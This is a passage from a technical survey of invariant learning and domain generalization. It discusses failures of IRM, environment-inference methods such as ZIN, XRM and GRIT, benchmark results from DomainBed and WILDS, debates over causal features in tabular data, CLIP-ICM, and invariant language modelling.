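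The usual remedies do not help. Adding training environments with $\beta_e$ below 0.28 does not change IRMv1's choice, and increasing the penalty weight makes it rely on colour more. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these settings, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM rather than worse, so imperfect training hid part of the failure.

In *The Missing Invariance Principle found*, Huh and Baidya (2022) propose swapping the label and the model's output in IRM's condition, so that the average output for a given label, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid Y]$, must be the same in every environment. They prove that, for general linear problems, a practical version of this condition yields invariant predictors if there are enough environments.

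But this condition also relies on a causal assumption, as the toxin example shows. Suppose only the variance of exposure changes, from 1 to 9, while both noise terms keep a variance of 1. The average exposure for severity $Y$ is then $0.5Y$ in one environment and $0.9Y$ in the other, whereas the average instrument reading is $Y$ in both. Under the new condition, we would therefore reject exposure, the cause, and accept the instrument reading.

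### When the constraint holds and IRM still chooses badly

Even the full constraint can leave several candidates, and IRM picks the one with the lowest training loss. In a second example from Kamath and colleagues, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$. Each feature is therefore invariant on its own, but no invariant rule uses both.

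$X_1$ equals 0 with probability $1/3$ in every environment, whereas $X_2$ equals 0 with probability $1/3 + 2\theta_e$. The loss is 0.47 for the rule based on $X_1$ and $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta_e$ for the rule based on $X_2$. If $\theta_e$ is negative in all training environments, the rule based on $X_2$ has the lower loss, so IRM chooses it. In a new environment with $\theta_e$ close to $1/3$, the relation between $X_2$ and the label is the same, but $X_2$ is almost always 0, and the chosen rule does no better than always predicting 0.

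Invariance across the training environments may not extend to new ones. Kamath and colleagues show that it does extend when the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the environments vary analytically along a parameter, which means that behaviour over any small range determines behaviour everywhere. Invariance across almost any two environments then implies invariance across all of them. If the variation is merely continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. For instance, shape could have a fixed error rate of 10% over the first quarter of the parameter's range and a changing one after that. If all the training environments came from the first quarter, shape would wrongly appear to be invariant.

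Every frequency measured in a real sample is noisy. Kamath and colleagues start with three environments in which shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time, then change the rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar changes for colour. IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty weight then returns the rule that always predicts 0, because no useful rule is exactly invariant any longer. So the penalty weight must be large enough to discourage the use of colour but small enough to tolerate sampling error.

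### Why the environments cannot come from the data alone

Many datasets don't record which environment each example came from. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that inputs and labels alone are then not enough to identify the invariant features, using an example in which the data could have been generated in two ways.

- The label follows the digit's shape with 25% errors. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
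- The label follows the colour with 15% errors. Shape matches the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other.

If someone shuffles the two halves together, shape matches the label in 75% of examples and colour in 85%, whichever history is true. Both match it in $0.75 \times 0.85 = 63.75\%$, and every other combination of shape, colour and label is also equally frequent under the two histories. A learning algorithm therefore receives the same data in both cases and has no basis for producing different models, even though the right feature is shape under the first history and colour under the second. More data of the same kind would not help. By the general theorem, any pooled distribution in their setting has such an alternative history, with the direct causes of the label as the invariant features.

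Environment labels make it possible to tell which feature is the true cause, since only the true cause has the same relation to the target label in both halves. Lin and colleagues confirmed this on images. With environment labels, IRM reached 66.4% test accuracy when shape was the cause and 84.7% when colour was. EIIL, which infers environments from a first model's errors, reached 67.2% and 17.8% in the same two cases.

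ZIN uses auxiliary information $Z$, such as the time or place of a photograph, instead of environment labels. It uses $Z$ to divide the data so that the invariance penalty is as large as possible, while training the model to keep that penalty small. Under some regularity assumptions, ZIN identifies the invariant features if two conditions hold, and both are also necessary.

1. Once the invariant features are known, $Z$ contains no further information about the label.
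2. For every spurious feature, some division by $Z$ changes its relation to the label.

The first condition rules out any $Z$ that directly causes the label or results from it. In a test on satellite data, ZIN was trained on other continents and then predicted land cover in Africa. It reached 66.1% accuracy with location as $Z$ but only 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues say the gap arises because climate itself helps predict land cover.

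The second condition requires a sufficiently varied $Z$. In one test, the task was to predict whether a person in a portrait was smiling, and gender was the spurious feature. With one recorded attribute as $Z$, such as whether the person looked young, ZIN had 47.6% accuracy in the worst test environment, the same as ERM. With seven attributes, ZIN had 67.3%. IRM reached 75.0% with environments based on gender itself.

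### Assuming that the shortcut is easier to learn

Some methods still infer the environments, relying on an assumption about learning to tell the shortcut from the invariant feature. Cross-risk minimization (XRM), introduced in *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023), assumes that networks learn the shortcut faster.

1. Split the training data at random and train one network on each half.
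2. During training, let each network predict the examples it is not trained on. Where it confidently contradicts a label, replace that label with its prediction, with a probability that rises with its confidence. For two classes and a confidence of 90%, the probability is 0.8.
3. Put every example that at least one of the final networks gets wrong, judged by the original label, in one environment and all other examples in the second.

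The replaced labels make both networks rely increasingly on whatever they learned first. If that was the background, the networks misclassify waterbirds on land, and these images end up in the environment of mistakes. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds with groups based on XRM's environments and 86.5% with human annotations.

Pezeshki and colleagues also tested the assumption on four versions of Colored MNIST. Networks learn colour faster than shape, so XRM should work only when shape is the invariant feature. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with group DRO trained on XRM's environments. The last column is the accuracy of a hypothetical model that uses only the invariant feature.

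| Pooled training data | Invariant feature | ERM | XRM | Invariant feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape matches 75%, colour 85% | shape | 37 | 71 | 75 |
| Shape matches 75%, colour 85% | colour | 85 | 57 | 85 |
| Shape matches 85%, colour 75% | shape | 67 | 82 | 85 |
| Shape matches 85%, colour 75% | colour | 75 | 40 | 75 |

The first two rows have indistinguishable training data, and so do the last two. XRM helps in one row of each pair and hurts in the other, as the impossibility result implies. The assumption is plausible for backgrounds in photographs, but it fails whenever the simple cue is also the right one.

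### Using pairs that differ only in the attribute

Pairs of examples can also replace environment labels. In *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a user supplies pairs that should get the same prediction, such as the same bird on land and on water. The method computes the difference between the two members of each pair in a pretrained model's features. It finds the $r$ directions in which these differences vary most, removes those directions from the features of all examples, and fits an ordinary classifier to what remains.

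The guarantee assumes that the features contain a linear subspace whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. The pairs must vary in every direction outside that subspace, and more strongly there than in any direction that matters for the label. In the bound on test loss, the error from estimating the directions shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of pairs. This error grows with the noise in the pairs relative to the weakest spurious direction, so many pairs that repeat one kind of change cannot make up for the absence of another. If $r$ is too small, some spurious direction remains, and for any classifier that uses it there are shifts that make the loss arbitrarily large.

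On UrbanCars, GRIT performed better when its pairs covered both shortcuts than when they covered only one. The background and a second object in each image both correlate with the type of car. ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 20.4%. GRIT reached 56.7% with 256 pairs that differed only in background, 43.8% with 256 that differed only in the object, and 71.9% with 128 of each. Bai and colleagues chose $r$ and the other settings using validation data with group labels, so these results depend on more information than the pairs provide. The user must also know both shortcuts in advance to obtain such pairs.

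### How the penalty changes what a model learns

The penalty weight in IRM and similar methods must be finite in practice, and different penalties reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut in different ways. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse this with Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how a magnet loses its magnetization as it warms. The theory expands the energy in powers of the magnetization and keeps the lowest terms. Wang, He and Cui replace the energy with the training objective and the magnetization with reliance on a feature.

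In their simplest model, the prediction is $w\theta X$, where $w$ controls how much of feature $X$ enters the representation and $\theta$ is the classifier's weight. After training, the reliance $\beta = w\theta$ has the size

$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\big(0,\ |a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{m + \lambda_4\gamma}.$$

$a$ is the average product of feature and label, $\mu$ is the strength of weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights), $m$ is the curvature of the ordinary loss, and $\gamma$ is the feature's sensitivity to the environment. $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ are the coefficients of penalties on $w^2$ and $(w\theta)^2$, respectively.

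With $a = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.2$, $m = 2.25$ and $\gamma = 1$, the reliance is 0.133 without a penalty. The first kind of penalty reduces it to zero at $\lambda_2 = 1.05$, while the second kind reduces it to 0.003 at $\lambda_4 = 100$ but never to zero. When the reliance is near zero, IRMv1's penalty behaves like the second kind, so it shrinks a weak shortcut without eliminating it. At large weights, its higher-order terms can make the reliance drop sharply or rise again.

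A penalty of the first kind can remove the wrong feature. It eliminates a feature once $\lambda_2$ exceeds

$$\lambda_{2,c} = \frac{a^2/\mu - \mu}{\gamma}.$$

For a stable feature with $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, this threshold is 10.5, so any penalty weight between 1.05 and 10.5 removes the shortcut above and keeps the stable feature. But a stronger shortcut with $a = 1$ that varies little between the training environments ($\gamma = 0.2$) has a threshold of 24, so raising the penalty weight would remove the stable feature before the shortcut.

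The formulas are exact only for this small model, although networks with one or more hidden layers followed the same broad patterns in the experiments. Using the formulas also requires knowing $\gamma$. Wang, He and Cui note that a finite number of training environments does not determine $\gamma$ without further structural or causal assumptions.

### What a practitioner must know in advance

Suppose a developer has labelled X-rays from five hospitals and wants a guarantee that a pneumonia classifier will work at a sixth. The developer must first know that the sixth hospital would give the same diagnosis for the same lungs as the other five. The data can show whether the five hospitals agree with one another, but not whether the sixth agrees with them.

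The developer must also know which other properties of the scans could change, and whether the five hospitals already differ in them. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear model, five environments are enough for at most four spurious dimensions. Metal tokens, scanner type, patient posture, exposure and image processing would already exceed that limit. For a nonlinear network, the new scans must also be similar enough to the old ones, and no theorem here gives a usable way to measure whether real images are.

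If nobody recorded which hospital each scan came from, the developer needs a substitute for that information and a reason to trust it. The ward where a scan was taken would not work as auxiliary information if doctors diagnose pneumonia more readily in intensive care. Scans of the same patient on two machines would reveal the effect of the machine, but not of posture. To use XRM, the developer would need some reason to believe that the network learns to recognize the hospital before the disease.

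Finally, the developer has to set the penalty weight, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to do so. The developer could hold out one of the five hospitals and tune the weight on it, but the result would be reliable only if that hospital differs from the other four in the same ways the sixth does.

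## What tests on images and tables found

A developer with no data from the sixth hospital has to choose the penalty weight some other way, and researchers who compare training methods face the same problem. Early comparisons used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings, and some researchers did not report how they chose their settings. From 2020 on, several groups ran large tests under uniform conditions, first mainly on images and later on tables.

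### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared ERM with 13 methods designed for new environments. Both researchers had helped to invent IRM. Their testbed, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets. Two consist of MNIST digits, coloured in one and rotated in the other. Terra Incognita consists of camera-trap pictures from Beery and colleagues, and VLCS combines photographs from four older collections. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with drawings and other styles.

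The procedure has four steps.

1. Hold out one environment for testing and train on the others, taking each environment in turn.
2. For each method and test environment, draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight, and train models with each.
3. Pick one of the 20 combinations by a fixed rule.
4. Run the whole study three times, with new random choices each time.

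This required 58,000 trained models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three rules for picking the settings.

- Training validation uses accuracy on held-back examples from the training environments.
- Leave-one-out validation omits each training environment in turn and uses accuracy on the omitted one.
- Test validation uses examples from the test environment, so it serves only as a reference.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over the seven datasets for ERM and four of the other methods. CORAL matches the means and covariances of a network's features across environments.

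| Method | Training validation | Leave-one-out validation | Test validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 65.6 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any model-selection rule. In their own results, CORAL was 1.8 points ahead under leave-one-out validation, but they found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. With training validation, most of IRM's deficit came from DomainNet, where it scored 33.9% and ERM scored 40.9%. The two were within about two points of each other on each of the other six datasets. Some of this similarity is expected because many of the methods become ERM when their penalty weight is zero, and a search over settings can choose a weight close to zero.

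On Colored MNIST, IRM's advantage over ERM depended heavily on the selection rule. Averaged over the test environments, IRM reached 67.7% accuracy and ERM 57.8% with test validation, but 52.0% and 51.5% with training validation. A model that ignores colour is less accurate on held-back training examples, so training validation tends to reject the models that IRM is meant to find.

Colored MNIST is also the only one of the seven datasets built around a shortcut. In the first version of the paper (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that in the other six, a new environment changes the images but probably not how they relate to their labels. DomainBed is therefore a better test of whether these methods help with a new visual style or place than of whether they can remove a shortcut.

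A larger network helped more than any of the special methods. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's average accuracy on the five datasets other than MNIST from 58.0% to 63.3%. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that information about the test data can still leak into the choice of settings under DomainBed's protocol, and recommends testing each trained model in several new environments instead of one.

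### WILDS

Few applications require a model trained only on photographs to classify cartoons, so the next step was to collect shifts that occur in practice. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with help from specialists in each field. Where possible, its validation data came from environments in neither the training set nor the test set, which avoids the bias of validating on data from the training environments.

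The table gives results for seven of the datasets. All figures are percentages, and higher is better. "Familiar" is the in-distribution comparison that Koh and colleagues chose for each dataset.

| Task | What changes | ERM, familiar | ERM, OOD | IRM, OOD | Group DRO, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in camera-trap pictures (F1) | camera | 47.0 | 31.0 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
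| Genetic changes in pictures of cells | experiment | 39.8 | 29.9 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Land use in satellite pictures (worst region) | year and region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Toxicity of online comments (worst group) | demographic group mentioned | 92.2 | 56.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Sentiment of product reviews (10th percentile of reviewers) | reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Code completion | repository | 75.4 | 67.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

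A drop like this can also mean that the new data are harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, for example, which makes single heads harder for any model to pick out. To check for this, Koh and colleagues trained a second model, where they had enough data, on a mixture that included data from the test distribution, and evaluated both models on that distribution. For wheat, the second model's accuracy was 63.3% and the first model's was 49.6%, so the difficulty of the new pictures does not explain the gap.

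IRM and group DRO beat ERM only on the online comments. That task differs from most of the others because every demographic group in the test also appears in the training data, although some groups are rare. Group DRO suits this problem because it focuses on the worst-performing group. IRM's gain came from the extra sampling of rare groups in Koh and colleagues' implementation, so it is not evidence for the invariance penalty. On the tissue slides, results varied by six to eight points between training runs, so the ranking there is unreliable.

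WILDS does not show how often ordinary training fails in practice, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets with a large drop in performance. They left out others without one, including a set of driving scenes from different places.

### Causal features in tables

Unlike pixels, the columns of a table have meanings, so researchers can sort them by what is known about causes and compare models built on different sets of columns. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The environments vary by task and include regions of the United States and types of college.

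They sorted the features with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. For diabetes, where the environments are racial groups, the 25 features fall into these groups:

- Causal (4 features): education, sex, marital status and having smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Each almost certainly affects the risk of diabetes, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- Arguably causal (17, including the 4 above): also weight, diet, exercise and income, among others. These plausibly affect diabetes, but diabetes may affect them too.
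- Anti-causal (6): high blood pressure, an earlier stroke, health insurance and other likely effects of diabetes.
- Other (2): the state where the person lives and the year of the survey.

For each task and feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles, neural networks and models that use methods designed for new environments. They tried 50 combinations of settings per method and chose among them by accuracy on validation data from the training environments. The main results come from about 42,000 models.

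In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the best accuracy in both familiar and new environments, within error bars. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label. Accuracy fell significantly less from familiar to new environments with all features in seven tasks. It fell less with only the causal features in just one, hospital mortality, where the model always predicted the most common label. In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in new environments.

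The size of the advantage depends on the comparison. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) trained models on eight of the same tasks with the same grouping of features. The table gives the models' average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Causal, familiar | Arguably causal, familiar | All, familiar | Causal, new | Arguably causal, new | All, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
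| XGBoost (decision trees) | 81.2 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 | 68.2 | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 54.4 | 62.3 | 59.7 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

With XGBoost, using all features raised accuracy in new environments by 7.1 points over using only the causal ones, but by only 0.3 points over using the arguably causal ones. Three of the five methods did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all features. Nastl and Hardt's result is therefore strong evidence against using only a short list of undisputed causes, but much weaker evidence against dropping features that could not plausibly affect the label. The accuracies are averages over five random combinations of settings, so the low figures for IRM and V-REx may largely reflect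 poor settings.

Nastl and Hardt checked whether their result depended on mistakes in how they sorted the features. They removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. These and other additional tests required about 460,000 more models. The findings also held for balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight and so does not reward a model for predicting the majority label.

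Subsets of the features clearly beat the full set on only one task, which was to predict whether a pupil would answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. The environments were schools. Leaving out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy at new schools. The tested skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, so this exception isn't evidence in favour of causal features.

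The automatic methods IRM, V-REx and three related ones never improved on ordinary models trained with the arguably causal features, in the eight tasks with enough training environments. However, Nastl and Hardt chose the methods' settings by accuracy in familiar environments, which puts such methods at a disadvantage. ICP, which searches through subsets of variables, returned features in only one of six tasks, predicting unemployment. One of the two features it chose was whether the person had worked in the previous week, which is an effect of being unemployed.

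### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the chosen causal features often lacked the stability that the theory requires. They re-examined three tasks where the gap between causal features and all features was especially large. In the income task, the relation between the label and two features classed as causal, race and place of birth, changed considerably between regions. In the public health coverage task, the same was true of age and of difficulties with vision and thinking. Many non-causal features had almost the same relation to the label everywhere, and a model restricted to causal features could not use them.

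Machlanski and colleagues infer that the features were misclassified or that there were hidden confounders. A third possibility follows from causal theory, which predicts a stable relation only between the label and all of its direct causes together. If income depends on both birthplace and education, the relation between birthplace and income can change just because education levels differ between regions. The health coverage task is also unusual because its environments are people with and without a disability, so vision difficulty is almost a record of which environment a person is in.

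They illustrate their point with simulated data,

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

where $x$ is the feature they call causal, $\mathbf{r}$ contains the features they call non-causal, and $s = 1$ in training. When $s$ stayed at 1 in the test, a linear model with all features did better. When $s$ changed to −1, the model with $x$ alone did better.

If $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are independent with mean zero and training data are unlimited, the mean squared error is $1 + (1-s)^2V$ with all features and $1 + s^2V$ with $x$ alone, where $V$ is the variance of $\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$. Using all features is therefore better as long as $s$ is above 1/2, meaning that the additional features' relation to the label has lost less than half its strength. But the simulation provides little evidence about causes as such, because $\mathbf{r}$ helps to produce $y$ in the equation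 just as $x$ does. It shows that a model should drop features whose relation to the label will change a lot, whether or not they are causes.

Machlanski and colleagues also criticize Nastl and Hardt for including features without first checking whether they were stable across environments. A developer could only check this by comparing training environments, and half of the 16 tasks lack two training environments with enough data. Checking against the test environment would mean choosing features using the data reserved for testing.

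### Hidden confounding

Reddy and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which a hidden common cause of features and label changes between environments. Suppose sicker patients receive larger doses of a drug that helps them. Let $U$ be the severity of the illness, which nobody records, $X$ the dose and $Y$ the patient's later health:

$$X := U + N, \qquad Y := X - 2U.$$

$N$ has mean 0 and variance 1. All patients have severity 0 in one hospital, 10 in a second and 20 in a third. Within each hospital, a larger dose means better health, but across hospitals larger doses go with worse health because the hospitals that give them have sicker patients. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

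A lab reading $W$ equals the hidden severity plus noise with variance 0.25. This makes it a proxy for severity, though it does not cause later health. The table compares three rules based on equal numbers of patients from the first two hospitals.

| Rule | Mean squared error in the third hospital |
|---|---|
| True effect of the dose, $Y = X - 10$ | 900 |
| Regression on the dose alone | 5.0 |
| Regression on the dose and the lab reading | 0.84 |

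The first rule has the correct causal effect, a slope of 1, and the constant that best fits the two training hospitals. It fails because the constant depends on severity. Regression on the dose alone gets the sign of the effect wrong but predicts fairly well, since the dose carries information about severity. Adding the non-causal lab reading improves predictions further, as long as the lab continues to measure severity the same way.

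In a similar simulation, Reddy and colleagues found that ordinary regression learned the wrong sign, and IRM, V-REx and group DRO behaved similarly. The model learned the right sign when given summaries of each environment, such as the average of $X$. In the hospital example, the average dose equals the severity, so the rule "dose minus twice the hospital's average dose" makes no errors. Applying the rule to a new hospital requires that hospital's doses but no labels.

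The mechanism is sound, but Reddy and colleagues give weak evidence that it operates in the real tables. They measure how much the relation between features and label changes with the environment by estimating the mutual information $I(Y;E \mid X)$, the amount by which knowing the environment reduces uncertainty about the label once the features are known. This quantity cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no label, but their estimates for seven of the eight datasets lie between 1.88 and 2.13, so those estimates must be wrong. Their other three estimates for each dataset imply values of $I(Y;E \mid X)$ between about 0.02 and 0.42. Even a correct positive value would not establish hidden confounding, because eligibility rules that differ between states could change the label directly.

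Their theoretical claim is also too strong. They state that under hidden confounding, if the features cause the label or the label causes the features,

$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) = I(\phi(X);Y \mid E) - I(\phi(X);Y \mid \hat{Y}).$$

The left side is the information that the prediction $\hat{Y}$ contains about the label. The first term on the right is the information that the model's features $\phi(X)$ contain about the label within an environment, and the second is the part that the prediction does not use. They conclude that a model must learn relations specific to each environment, and they repeat this claim in the 2026 conference version of the paper.

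The formula fails in a simple case. Suppose that, because of hidden economic policies, every household in one state is poor and receives food stamps, while every household in another is rich and does not. If the states are equally large, income predicts the label perfectly in the pooled data, so the left side is 1 bit. Within each state, every household has the same label, so the right side is 0. Environment-specific relations can help, as in the hospital example, but this argument does not prove that they are necessary.

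ICP provides better evidence that something is missing from the tables. Nastl and Hardt applied it to six tasks, and in four of them the test rejected every subset of features, as expected if hidden variables differ between environments. With many thousands of examples, though, the test can also reject a subset because of differences too small to matter for prediction.

### What remains of the causal claim

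The theorem about worst-case error still holds, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge. It assumes that the table contains all the direct causes of the label, that the mechanism producing the label stays the same, and that other variables can change without limit. The two replies explain how real tables can violate the first two conditions. Neither presents a real dataset on which models using expert-chosen causal features generalize better than models using all features.

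The third condition also matters, because moderate changes often do not make non-causal features harmful. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features did better only when the shift was strong and affected anti-causal features alone. Correctly chosen constraints succeeded on coloured digits and altered backgrounds in tests where researchers had deliberately changed or removed the correlation between an attribute and the label. Such correlations may seldom change this much when a model is applied to new regions or new survey respondents.

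Nastl and Hardt suggest another reason why using all features works well. If each environment contains the same cases in different proportions, they argue, the best classifier for one is also the best for the others. This is true if the proportions depend only on the features, but it can fail if they also depend on the label. Suppose 60% of people with certain features have the label "yes". If a new environment has twice as many of these people with the label "no", the share with "yes" falls to 43% and the best prediction changes from "yes" to "no".

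For tables like these, the sensible default is to train on all available features. Causal knowledge still helps predict which relations are likely to stop holding, for instance when a hospital is about to replace the instrument that produces a lab reading. But the relation between a feature considered causal and the label can still be unstable, and many non-causal features are stable enough to be worth keeping.

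### Vision-language models

CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, is a step from image classifiers towards language models. One network maps images, and another maps text, to vectors in a shared space. CLIP can classify an image without further training (zero-shot prediction) by finding the phrase, such as "a photo of a dog", whose vector is closest to the image's. Alternatively, one can train a linear classifier on the image vectors and leave the networks unchanged.

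Song, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models*, tested both approaches on VLCS. They trained the linear classifier on three of the four collections and tested it on the fourth. The table shows their results in percent, along with DomainBed's ERM results on the same collections.

| Model | C | L | S | V | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with a 50-layer network | 97.7 | 64.3 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 77.5 |
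| CLIP with a trained linear classifier | 93.7 | 65.4 | 76.4 | 79.1 | 78.7 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 99.9 | 70.1 | 73.5 | 86.1 | 82.4 |

Training on labelled pictures from the other collections gave lower accuracy than zero-shot prediction on three of the four collections. This may be because the trained classifier picked up features specific to its training collections, although the two approaches also set class boundaries differently.

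Song and colleagues take CLIP's low accuracy on L as a sign that it generalizes poorly. But L is also the hardest collection for the ERM network, so its pictures may be difficult or its labels unreliable. As with the wheat pictures, training on part of L and testing on the rest would show whether this is the case. CLIP's training data may also have included many pictures similar to those in VLCS, in which case the collections are not new to it.

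The proposed remedy, CLIP-ICM, assumes that each image comes from hidden factors of two kinds, invariant factors, which do not depend on the environment, and variant factors, which do. Unlabelled data from interventions is enough to identify the invariant factors in CLIP's vectors, and the method then makes zero-shot or linear predictions from those factors alone.

Song and colleagues prove that a classifier based only on invariant factors has the same error in every environment. Its worst-case error is therefore lower than an ordinary classifier's if its training error is lower. But a classifier restricted to some of the features can seldom achieve a lower training error than one that can use them all.

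The CLIP-ICM paper reports that its method significantly improves CLIP's out-of-distribution performance on standard datasets. The importance of such a gain depends on whether the competing methods had equally good settings. In DomainBed, changing only the rule for selecting settings raised ERM's accuracy on Terra Incognita from 41.4% to 53.0%, but changed its accuracy on VLCS by less than half a percentage point.

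## Environments in text: classifiers and language-model pretraining

A camera-trap picture usually comes with a record of which camera took it, and a medical scan comes with the name of a hospital. Texts have sources too, but there are many ways to group them. One could split a collection of product reviews by reviewer, year, website or type of product, and each split would make different correlations look stable.

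Researchers have divided text into environments in several ways. *IMO* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) treats a whole dataset as one environment, so a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews must also work on tweets. Lopez-Paz suggests that for a language model, the context in which someone asks a question serves as the environment. Cheng (2026) points out in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* that datasets of reasoning problems do not come sorted into groups with the same logic, and constructs the groups instead.

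In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) study hospital notes written by different caregivers. Patients with certain conditions go to certain caregivers, so a classifier can learn to predict the diagnosis from the writing style. Because the cause of this correlation is known, they don't need an invariance penalty. Instead, they have a language model rewrite each note in the style of other caregivers, which breaks the link between style and diagnosis. If one caregiver always records blood pressure and mostly sees patients with high blood pressure, a careless rewrite in that style might include invented readings, so they also use the patient's recorded data.

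If nobody has split the data into environments, an algorithm can propose a split. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) introduced one such algorithm, EIIL, in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. But inputs and labels alone cannot determine which feature is the shortcut, as the two histories of the coloured digits showed.

### How the split decides what is spurious

Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, argue that it is unclear which variables a causal graph for language modelling should contain, and that there are too many unwanted correlations to remove one by one. They propose instead to choose environments and keep only what is stable across them, so the choice of environments defines which correlations count as spurious.

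They illustrate this with a model that must fill the gap in "___ is the best doctor". Existing models score "he" much higher than "she", although nothing in the sentence indicates gender. If "doctor" is associated with "he" in one environment but not in another, the relation is unstable, and an invariant model should drop it. In "___ is the best doctor, she is great!", the right word is "she" in every environment, so the model should keep that relation. If "doctor" were associated with "he" equally often in all the environments, the relation between those two words would also count as invariant.

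Invariant prediction can also discard useful relations. The word after "cell" is often "membrane" in biology abstracts and "phone" in advertisements. With these two genres as environments, the relation between "cell" and the next word is unstable, but neither prediction is a mistake in its own genre. A model can keep both if its features also include the genre, because a single rule ("membrane" in biology, "phone" in advertisements) is then best in both environments.

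Features that identify the environment satisfy IRM's condition whatever else they contain, including shortcuts, because the environment then adds no information. Suppose a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and a negation word goes with contradiction 70% of the time in news and 90% of the time in fiction. Negation alone violates the condition, but adding genre satisfies it, because one classifier can then output 0.7 for news and 0.9 for fiction. News reports are usually easy to tell from novels, so natural genres may do little to stop a flexible model from using shortcuts.

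### Training a language model as a game

Peyrard and colleagues apply the idea to existing language models by training them further in a different way. These models learn by predicting hidden words from the surrounding text.

1. Keep the main body of the model, which turns text into features, and give each environment its own output head, which turns the features into a score for every word in the vocabulary.
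2. Take a batch of text from the first environment and predict its hidden words from the average of all the heads' scores.
3. Compute the ordinary loss on these predictions, then update only the body and the first environment's head.
4. Repeat this for the second environment and its head, and so on in turn.

With $\phi$ for the body, $w_e$ for the head of environment $e$ and $n$ environments, the prediction is

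$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n} w_e \circ \phi(x)\Big).$$

The method, called iLM, relies on an earlier result instead of an invariance penalty. The result shows that the IRM problem is solved by the equilibrium of a game in which each environment trains its own head and the heads are averaged. At an equilibrium, no environment can lower its loss by changing its own head. Changing one head can move the average anywhere, so the average must already be the best classifier for every environment, which is IRM's constraint.

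Otherwise the heads drift apart, as a simplified case with one feature and two environments shows. The best weight on the feature is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second, and both heads start at 0.7. The first environment moves its head to 0.3, which brings the average to 0.5. The second then moves its head to 1.5, which brings the average to 0.9. The next moves are to −0.5 and 2.3, and the gap keeps growing. The game can settle only if the body stops supplying the feature.

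Real training stops after a fixed number of small steps, so it need not reach an equilibrium. Peyrard and colleagues trained a model for 5,000 steps on four environments, two made of business emails and two of medical abstracts. The heads moved steadily apart, and those for different kinds of text moved further apart than those for the same kind. The researchers take this as a sign that the heads retain information about their environments. The divergence also resembles the example above, which suggests that the body was still supplying features whose relation to the hidden words differed between emails and abstracts.

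### Controlled tests and mixed corpora

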